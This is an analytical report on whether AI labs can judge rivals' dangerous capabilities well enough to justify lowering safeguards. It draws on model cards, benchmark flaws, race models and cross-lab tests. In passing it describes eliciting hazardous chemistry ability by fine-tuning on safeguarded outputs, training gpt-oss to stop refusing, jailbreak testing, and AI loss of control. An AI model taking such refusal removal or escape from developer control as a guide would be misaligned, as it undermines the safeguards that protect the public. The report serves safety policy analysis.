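Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training an open model further on a safeguarded model's innocent-looking answers could close about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between the open model and an unrestricted leading model. The gain was larger when the safeguarded model was more capable. A correct verdict that a rival's open-weight model is below a threshold may therefore go out of date as safeguarded models improve, even if the rival does nothing.

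### Accidents and loss of control

Whether attackers have an alternative matters much less for accidents. A chatbot that worsens a user's delusions or helps with a suicide attempt harms the person using it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that weak protection harms one user in 100,000. A rival with 50 million users would then harm 500 people, and a lab with 200 million users that adopted the same protection would harm another 2,000, even if it had judged the rival's model correctly. The total would stay the same only if the lab's users would otherwise have used the rival's model.

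Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing loss of control. With two such models, the risk roughly doubles, to 1.99% if the chances are independent. They also speculate that escaped models might exchange code and become harder to control together.

Independent risks add up in this way only while they are small. At high levels of risk, the marginal comparison makes each developer's contribution look small, and a forum post called *marginal risk is bs* attacks it partly for this reason. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2%, and without one of them it would still be 96%. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, although each would be intolerably dangerous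 by itself. One reply to the post objects that developers don't justify their work this way, but continue because they think their presence improves the odds of a good future. That is a separate argument, and showing that a rival is weak doesn't prove it.

Courts may not accept the comparison either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have become ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions all five would be liable. An AI company that had recognised a risk and then weakened its protection against it would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

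### A worked example

The danger of an overestimate depends on how much harm the mistake does compared with the benefit of being right. The numbers below are illustrative.

A lab is considering lowering its safeguards against biological misuse because a rival may have crossed the threshold. This would save money and time worth 1 unit. If the rival has crossed it, attackers already have a source of help, so the change adds only 0.5 units of harm. If the rival has not, the lab's model becomes the first poorly guarded model with this ability, and the change adds 9 units of harm.

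| | Rival has crossed the threshold | Rival has not crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of lowering safeguards | 1 | 1 |
| Added harm | 0.5 | 9 |
| Net result | +0.5 | −8 |

The loss from a mistake is 16 times the gain from being right. Lowering the safeguards is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that the rival has crossed the threshold are better than 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

Suppose the lab initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival's model has crossed the threshold. The lab's test flags 90% of models above the threshold and 10% of those below it. Out of 100 such models, 20 have crossed and 80 have not. The test flags 18 of the 20 and 8 of the 80, so the chance that a flagged model has crossed is 18 in 26, or 69%.

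At 69%, lowering the safeguards leads to an expected loss of about 2.1 units, even though the test is right nine times in ten and many people would call its result strong evidence. A positive result from a second, independent test with the same accuracy would raise the probability to 95%, which justifies the change with an expected gain of only 0.1 units. If the lab had started at 10% instead of 20%, two positive results would raise the probability to only 90%, and the lab should keep its safeguards.

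The second test helps that much only if its errors are independent of the first test's, and tests that share a source tend to have the same errors. A lab might read a benchmark score in the rival's announcement, then find the same score in an analyst's report and count it twice. Or it might run two benchmarks whose answers had both leaked into the rival's training data, so the model scores well on both without having the skill.

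If the second test repeated all eight false alarms, the probability would stay near 69%. If it repeated four of them and still detected 90% of the models that had crossed, the probability would rise to only 80%. It would pass 94% only if the test repeated no more than about one of the eight. A lab therefore gains more from a test that could fail in a different way, such as a practical laboratory task, than from another list of exam questions.

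The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of rivals tested, because a single rival crossing the threshold is enough to trigger a competitor clause. If a lab tests six rivals that are all below the threshold, and each test has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). After twelve such tests it is 72%. A lab that keeps looking for a rival dangerous enough to justify lower safeguards will therefore probably find one, even if no rival has crossed the threshold. Requiring a second independent test to confirm each alarm would cut the figure for six rivals to about 6%.

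### Sudden and gradual erosion

A mistake by one lab can spread to others. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which a single company abandons a safety norm and the others lower their safeguards to avoid falling behind, so the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry.

An overestimate could start this process even if no company is irresponsible. Suppose lab A wrongly believes that lab B has released a dangerous, poorly guarded model, and lowers its own safeguards in response. Lab A's model is now dangerous and poorly guarded. Lab C can test it, correctly find that it has crossed the threshold, and lower its own safeguards too. By the time lab A discovers its mistake, other companies have a valid reason to keep their safeguards low.

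*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that AI labs face pressure to follow their rivals because they are private companies with multibillion-dollar valuations and an incentive to win market share. It proposes that they coordinate on safety research instead. The paper argues from incentives and doesn't measure how often labs give in to the pressure.

Williams and colleagues also warn that safeguards can erode slowly, through the "boiling frog" effect. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use.

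In a hypothetical case, a novice succeeds 1 time in 100 without AI, and a company will accept an increase of up to 1 percentage point from any new model. Ten successive releases each raise the novice's success rate by half a point. All ten pass if the company uses a post-AI baseline, which compares each release with the one before it, and the novice ends up succeeding 6 times in 100. The third release would have exceeded the limit if the company had compared it with the novice's success rate without AI (a pre-AI baseline).

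An overestimate has the same effect in a single step. Suppose the best available model gives the novice 2 chances in 100, but the company believes it gives him 5. The company can then release a model that does give him 5 and record no added risk.

### What models of technology races find

Game theorists have studied the related question of whether competitors take more risks when they know more about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI is safe, so if the winner chooses 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

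A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing only its own precautions.

The table gives the result for n teams, with precautions capped at 1. In the formulas, x is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the second-best team. The last column applies the formulas to two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2.

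| What each team knows | Winner's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / (en) | 0% |
| Only its own capability | x / (en − e + 1) | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e | 42% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this example. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so a reckless winner appears only when every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind. But this knowledge can also make the race safer. With e and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's.

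Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their two-state model, the outcome also depends on luck, and a parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 77% chance when m is 6.

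They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, above about m = 6 in the example they plotted. Below that, public knowledge is less dangerous, because states that see a wide gap between them compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that see they are close. They also considered a version in which the loser's technology adds to the chance of disaster, which seems closer to AI, where several companies release models. Each state then invested less in safety, because it received less of the benefit.

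Neither model directly supports the worry about overestimates. In both, competitors either lack information about a rival or have accurate information, so none holds a false belief. The modeled competitors also cut precautions to go faster, whereas a competitor clause lets a developer cut them because they seem pointless.

A small extension of the winner-takes-all version shows how a false belief about a rival could raise the risk. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and the leader is ahead by 0.6. If the leader knows this, it chooses precautions of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If it overestimates the other team and thinks it is ahead by only 0.2, it chooses precautions of 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If it underestimates the other team and thinks it is ahead by 0.9, it chooses precautions of 0.9 and loses the race. The trailing team takes no precautions at maximum enmity,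 so the chance of disaster is then 100%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical cases of both overestimating and underestimating a rival. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the US learned that this was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The US had also underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and given its own a low priority until Sputnik went up in October 1957. The US then hurried and launched its first satellite within four months.

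In the missile case, an overestimate contributed to an arms build-up, but the case doesn't show how much of the build-up the mistake caused. The United States kept building missiles after it learned that the estimate was too high, and had more than 1,000 by 1965, four years later, so it must have had other reasons.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models a different decision, whether a state deploys a risky technology before it knows how to make it safe. In its model, a trailing state that isn't very capable holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If AI developers behave similarly, a leader that overrates a weak rival may be preparing for an unlikely reckless release.

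### When the rival really is unprotected

The case for matching a rival is strongest when the rival has released an equally capable open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that anyone with the model can trivially disable the monitoring and filters supplied with it, and that copies spread quickly and irreversibly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open-weight models usually trail the best closed models by only several months.

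If that lag holds, a closed model's safeguards may keep a dangerous ability away from skilled attackers for less than a year. After that, those attackers can use the open-weight model, while the lab still pays for its classifiers and refuses some legitimate biologists. The risk of misuse alone then seems a weak reason to keep every safeguard. The lab could relax the safeguards that most obstruct legitimate researchers and keep those that stop novices, who gain least from the open-weight model because it is difficult to run. It would still need its protections against accidents and loss of control.

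A lab has the least excuse for overestimating an open-weight rival, since it can download the model and test it without refusals. The argument that an overestimate can raise total risk is much weaker for a closed rival, whose developer can quickly add safeguards.

Demanding very strong evidence about rivals is also risky, because a lab that waits for 94% confidence may say nothing while a dangerous model is already in use. The Singapore Consensus argues that because open-weight models will inevitably spread, it is critical to build awareness and resilience. Those preparations take time, and underestimating a rival leaves less time for them.

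The lab can avoid this by setting different standards of proof for lowering safeguards and for raising an alarm. Suppose that warning governments and network defenders does 1 unit of harm, and prevents 9 units if the rival has crossed the threshold. A warning is worthwhile whenever the probability that the rival has crossed it is above 11%. The lab in the worked example started at 20%, so it should warn them before running any tests. It should still keep its own safeguards after the first test comes back positive.

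A negative result from the same test would cut the probability to about 3%, and the lab could withdraw the warning. But if the rival's model refused so many questions that the test would detect only half of the models above the threshold, a negative result would leave the probability at 12%, and the warning should stay in place.

### Evidence from practice

The case against matching a rival is still mostly theoretical. Nobody seems to have documented a company that overestimated a rival, lowered its safeguards and caused harm as a result. No company has publicly invoked a competitor clause, so researchers have little to examine.

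Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a comparison with other models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI had measured the other models itself, which is much better evidence than a rival's announcement. But if OpenAI had overestimated their capabilities, gpt-oss would still have looked less risky than it was, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn it after release.

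Written commitments also appear to have weakened. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' policies and warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively. During their work, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and Google DeepMind made several of its definitions less precise, neither with a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the changes reflected lower standards or lessons learned, and their account does not link the changes to a judgement about a rival's model.

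## What model cards, papers and public claims show about a rival's model

A lab that can't properly test a rival's closed model has to rely on what the rival has published. These documents can establish quite a lot, such as which tests the developer ran and which safeguards it decided to switch on. But a careless reader can easily infer more than they support, and so overrate or underrate the model.

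### Precautionary declarations

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic announced that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. A competitor could therefore be wrong to conclude from the protections that the model could seriously help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

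The timing of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 protections partly reflected planning. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them for future models while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. A competitor could safely conclude little more than that Anthropic could not show Opus 4 was well below the threshold and had ruled out the need for still stronger protections.

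In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, though it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT agent can operate a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5's reasoning model the following month. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

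An outside analyst's blog post, *ChatGPT Agent*, observes that the agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI treated the agent as High but had not treated o3 that way, so a competitor that looked only at the label would have inferred a large increase in danger that the test results did not show.

Press reports can make this worse. Fortune (2025) presented ChatGPT agent as a tool that could aid bioweapon development, although it quoted an OpenAI researcher who said the company couldn't be sure. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, by contrast, first reported that Opus 4 had not technically passed the threshold, then added that Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had.

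A competitor has more reason to believe a developer's declaration of high risk when it rests on direct evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, Meta judged that its Muse Spark model would pose a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. Meta said it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack, but it also reported direct evidence of high-risk abilities.

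A purely precautionary declaration can mislead competitors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer treats a model as High whenever it sees at least a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If the chances for its declared models are spread evenly between 20% and 100%, and the developer judges them accurately, about 60% of those models have crossed. A competitor that takes every declaration as proof will be wrong about 40% of the time. The lab in the earlier worked example needed about 94% confidence before it lowered its safeguards, so the 60% from a declaration would be far too little. It would be more than enough to warn the people who defend against attacks, which required 11% in that example.

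Using such a declaration to justify weaker safeguards is also selective, because Anthropic and OpenAI both announced stronger protections along with the label. A lab that did this would be accepting the rival's claim about the danger while ignoring what it said about the protections.

### One model, several scores

A test score depends on how the test was run, even though it looks more reliable than a label. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. The report included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI asked for the single correct answer to each question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1.

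SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in the format it recommends, which is considerably harder because the model must pick out every correct answer. In this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format may have hit a ceiling that hid the improvement, so a competitor relying on OpenAI's report would have underestimated o3.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if GPT-5.5 succeeded within 12 attempts. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, Meta reported results for 1 to 30 attempts, while Anthropic reported a single-attempt score for Claude Opus 4.7. If a model has an independent 20% chance of solving each challenge on each attempt, its expected score is 20% with one attempt, 93% with 12 and 99.9% with 30. The right number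 of attempts to allow depends on the attack. A criminal working on a stolen file at home can retry many times, while one probing a bank's network may be caught after the first failure.

The software around a model can greatly affect its test scores. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cyberattacks. When Astra came out in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for its ARC-AGI-3 test, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training. Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

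Neither score is wrong. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, because every model gets the same software. A lab that set its own model's standard score beside Astra's 99.9% would exaggerate OpenAI's lead. But a capability threshold usually concerns what a model can do with suitable tools, and then the better set-up is the more relevant one. Had this been a test of hacking ability, a lab that used only the lower score might have missed a crossing. (ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous abilities, so neither figure puts Astra above or below a threshold.)

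Even a single outside evaluator may publish more than one result for the same model. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and did not consider the figures robust. A competitor that quotes only one of them is in effect choosing which conclusion readers will draw.

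### Faulty tests and leaked answers

A benchmark can also be defective even when the developer runs it carefully. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and an automatic test checks whether the model's code solves each one. Developers have used it in marketing and as safety evidence. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists it among the tests OpenAI used to judge how well the agent could work on its own.

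In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% (about 82) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

These defects bias a score in opposite directions. A faulty test marks good code as wrong, so the model looks weaker than it is. A model that has seen the answer may pass without having the skill. A competitor can't assume the two effects cancel out, because it doesn't know how much of the benchmark was in the rival's training data.

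Very high scores are especially suspect. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, and a model that has memorised the published solutions can pass a faulty test that an independently written solution would fail. A score above 84% doesn't prove memorisation, though, because some correct solutions may still pass the faulty tests. The fault rate in the problems OpenAI examined also can't be assumed to hold for the other 362, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that models found hard.

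A lab judging a rival's model should prefer questions that the rival cannot have seen. It could write new ones and run them through an ordinary account, though the model may refuse to answer questions about weapons. A private test held by an outside evaluator would avoid some of this trouble if the evaluator has access to a version that doesn't refuse.

### From written tests to the laboratory

Even an honestly reported score on a sound benchmark may not show that a model is dangerous. Leading models already scored like experts on biology tests in 2025. Reed and colleagues compared the six chemical and biological results in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro with human scores. The model beat the human experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the humans had taken a harder version of the virology test.

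OpenAI's High threshold instead concerns whether a novice with the model can do meaningfully more in practice. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, one that could use leading AI models from mid-2025 and one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted physical laboratory tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from its genetic material.

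Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the whole process. A competitor that had inferred from the benchmark scores that these models could turn beginners into virologists would have been wrong.

But the trial can't show that AI gives no help. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. A trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had raised the rate from 6.6% to about 22%.

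The results for individual tasks were also somewhat more favourable to AI, with the AI group doing better on four of the five. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval went from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success modestly less likely or more than two and a half times as likely.

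The models in the trial are also more than a year old. No similar laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, and newer models may be better at explaining procedures or spotting a beginner's mistakes in a photograph. People may have become better at using models, too. The trial is therefore a good reason to doubt that a high score on a virology quiz means a model has crossed a threshold, but a weak reason to believe that a rival's current model is below one.

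A study with volunteers doesn't cover every user the capability thresholds are meant to cover. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same model, and someone planning an attack could spend longer using it than a volunteer would. Developers could test those cases separately, but such trials are slow and expensive. Until they do, a competitor has to treat the benchmark as evidence about only one part of the task, mainly knowledge and troubleshooting on paper.

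### What developers leave out

The Future of Life Institute compared what nine companies had disclosed about their main models by 3 June 2026. The table shows the results for chemical and biological risk, the area companies have tested most.

| Company and model | Tests for chemical and biological risk | Methods for bringing out the model's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Several, including work with experts | Tools, extra thinking time, versions with refusals removed |
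| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Several, including outside tests | Tools, repeated attempts, versions with fewer refusals for outside testers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Several, including outside tests | A mode with more thinking time, with other details in a report on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Several | Tools, repeated attempts, a version with fewer refusals |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Mostly benchmark scores | Safeguards removed, with little further detail |
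| DeepSeek, V4 | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Mistral, Large 3 | None disclosed | None disclosed |

A gap in the table doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. DeepSeek may have tested whether V4 could help with biological weapons and not published the results, or it may never have run such a test. Competitors are likely to interpret the gap based on what they already believe about the company.

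None of the nine companies reported a controlled trial of whether its main model helps people cause harm. Anthropic had run two trials for the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind drew on early results from a laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model. Results from older models are useful background, but they can't reveal an ability that only the new version has.

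Labs sometimes publish these documents late or not at all. Google let users try an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, three months before it published the report that Reed and colleagues examined. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. Grok 4's performance on cyber tests exceeded specific thresholds in a draft of xAI's safety framework. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds, so a competitor that read only that version would not have known that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

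Policies offer little assurance about what future cards will contain. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in their study against 65 criteria borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Five companies scored zero for explaining why their elicitation methods would be thorough enough to match what real attackers could do. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good private practices could still score badly. They also predate the third version of Anthropic's policy.

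The same study found that none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. So when a model card includes a few favourable sentences from an outside tester, a competitor can't assume the tester was free to write what it liked, though it may have been.

No company in the study scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum acceptable rate of successful jailbreaks. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had put in place the security controls that its framework requires at High. It adds that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

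Anthropic gave more detail when it activated ASL-3. Besides the classifiers and the rewards for reporting jailbreaks, it reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. It also explained what it was not trying to stop, such as jailbreaks that work only in isolated cases. A competitor could learn a lot about the design from this, but Anthropic gave no failure rate. It said only that tests suggested a substantial reduction in successful jailbreaks.

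Developers can have good reasons to leave out details of their tests. A precise account of a biological test may help an attacker, and published questions may end up in the next model's training data. Commercial deadlines also leave little time for careful documentation. But a developer with something to hide can give the same reasons, which makes it hard for a competitor to tell why details are missing.

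### Reporting standards

A common format would make some of these omissions easier to spot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks developers to explain what a test is meant to show, how they scored it, which version of the model they used and which safeguards were on. It also asks them to describe their elicitation methods, give the uncertainty in the result and compare the result with human performance.

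Several of these requirements help outsiders judge whether a rival's model has crossed a threshold. Developers should say in advance which results would establish a dangerous ability, which would rule it out, and what evidence would prove their overall conclusion wrong. Otherwise, when a model passes a test for a dangerous ability, its developer can decide afterwards that the test was too easy and leave its verdict unchanged, and outsiders can't tell whether the developer was right.

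When a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's confirmation in the report. This would suit competitors, who rarely need the questions about pathogens but do need some assurance that the questions were hard and that the model wasn't simply refusing to answer them.

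Reed and colleagues compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed available. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, then the whole team settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full, but no single report came close to meeting all 16. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, fully described elicitation or stated concretely what would prove the conclusions wrong.

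The companies often left out different details. For the virology test, Google DeepMind reported the uncertainty but not the human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported the experts' scores but not the uncertainty. A competitor comparing the three models would have lacked information about each.

A score reported without its uncertainty can be very misleading when the test is small. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model answers 70% of such a set correctly, the 95% interval is roughly 16 percentage points either way. A competitor who saw 60% for one model and 75% for another might think the gap was meaningful, when chance could easily explain it.

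The three reports came out before the standard existed, so the scores don't show that the companies ignored it. The Future of Life Institute's comparison shows that some later cards contain more information about elicitation. A perfect score would not prove that the tests were good, because McCaslin and colleagues set out to judge only the quality of the reporting, and a developer could document a weak test well.

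### Reading the Claude Opus 4.7 card

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in 2026, would trigger OpenAI's competitor clause only if OpenAI found that the model had reached High or Critical ability by OpenAI's definitions and that Anthropic lacked comparable safeguards. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's summary of the model card.

| What Anthropic reports | What OpenAI could rely on | What OpenAI would have to test |
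|---|---|---|
| It is hard to be confident whether the model can help produce known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic's tests did not rule this out | Whether a novice gets meaningful help |
| The model is below the threshold for new kinds of weapon | Experts working with Anthropic found real weaknesses | Whether other experts could get further |
| The model solved 96% of a set of 35 hacking challenges, counting single attempts | It is good at short, well-defined hacking tasks | What it can do against defended systems with the best settings |
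| Protections are at least as strong as ASL-3 | Anthropic has committed itself publicly to a level of protection | How often the protections fail |
| The model cannot automate AI research to the level of Anthropic's threshold | This is Anthropic's considered view | Little, without Anthropic's records |

Anthropic gives unusually useful information about what the model could and couldn't do in biology. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tested it and found it good at drawing together published research, but less useful on tasks that required a new approach. It failed to anticipate problems, gave protocols that lacked depth and overstated how likely some steps were to work. This was a serious attempt to find dangerous abilities, because Anthropic tested the model with tools, longer thinking time and versions without the usual refusals.

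OpenAI could reasonably believe that these weaknesses were real, but it could not conclude that they would stop a determined attacker, since eleven people can explore only a few approaches. It also could not treat Anthropic's uncertainty about known weapons as a positive finding. Anthropic ran no controlled trial with Opus 4.7, so OpenAI can't learn from the card how much better a novice would do with the model than without it.

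The hacking scores are harder to interpret. Anthropic ran these tests at the default effort setting and without extended thinking, although it gave the model a separate tool for reasoning between steps. A user who raised the effort setting and turned on extended thinking might get better results. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model on a simulated corporate network, in an attack that would take a person more than ten hours. The model completed the equivalent of about five hours of that work. This test is better evidence of practical ability than a puzzle score, although it is still a simulation.

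Anthropic also tried to reduce the model's cyber abilities selectively during training. The reduced version is the relevant one for judging what an ordinary customer could do. But OpenAI shouldn't assume that the card shows the strongest cyber abilities Anthropic could build into a model, or those a thief could restore by retraining stolen weights. Anthropic's policy has no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so OpenAI would have to apply its own definitions to the results.

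The card's description of safeguards gives OpenAI no grounds for invoking the clause over biology. Anthropic reports protections at or above ASL-3, and OpenAI would have to show that they were weaker than its own. It could try jailbreaks through an ordinary account, within Anthropic's terms of use. One success would expose a weakness, but OpenAI would need many more attempts to estimate how often attackers succeed, and it would have to run the same test on its own model for comparison.

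The verdict on AI research is the hardest to check. Anthropic judged that its models had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress and were not close to replacing its senior researchers. It based this partly on a capability index and partly on the judgement of the officer responsible for its policy, who had talked to staff and watched how they worked. OpenAI could test Opus 4.7 on its own research problems, but using the model through an account would not show how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working.

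## Tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on other developers' models

A lab that finds a rival's model card too vague can test the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2025. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with three Chinese models. That summer, the two companies also tested each other's closed models. Anthropic had already made a public claim about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but published much less evidence for it.

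### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to find out how dangerous it could become. They assumed an attacker would have technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

The team began by rewarding gpt-oss for answering harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer questions from public and private collections. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team used o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

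For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 practice challenges and gave it a command line and a web browser. The training helped very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, and 74% of the time the retrained one didn't try the browser. On professional-level challenges, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish, and no model completed any of them without hints.

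Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them, which is probably too many for an intruder on a live network.

### The comparison with Chinese models

The team compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking in biology, but only with o3 in hacking. The study therefore can't show whether any of the Chinese models was capable at hacking.

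| Biology test | Task | Human experts | Retrained gpt-oss against the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20%, which retrained gpt-oss beat | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions that usually require experience or contacts in the field | 63% for a strong individual, which every model beat | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
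| ProtocolQA | Correct mistakes in published procedures | 42% for the median expert, which no model reached | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correct mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual, which no model reached | Clearly better than all three |

The retrained model was generally the most capable open-weight model in the study, but it scored well below o3 on most of these tests. It beat o3 only on Tacit Knowledge, by one point. In the model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on that test too.

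On TroubleshootingBench, even gpt-oss without the dangerous training did significantly better than the Chinese models. Of all the results, this one fits least well with the view that gpt-oss added little. OpenAI built the test from 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that weren't available online, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the virology test discussed earlier, ran four more tests with OpenAI. Retrained gpt-oss scored on average about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. That gap is small, since on a test with 101 questions, like the virology test, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about 10 points either way. Averaging four tests reduces the noise, but Wallace and colleagues still describe their results as noisy.

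### Unequal effort

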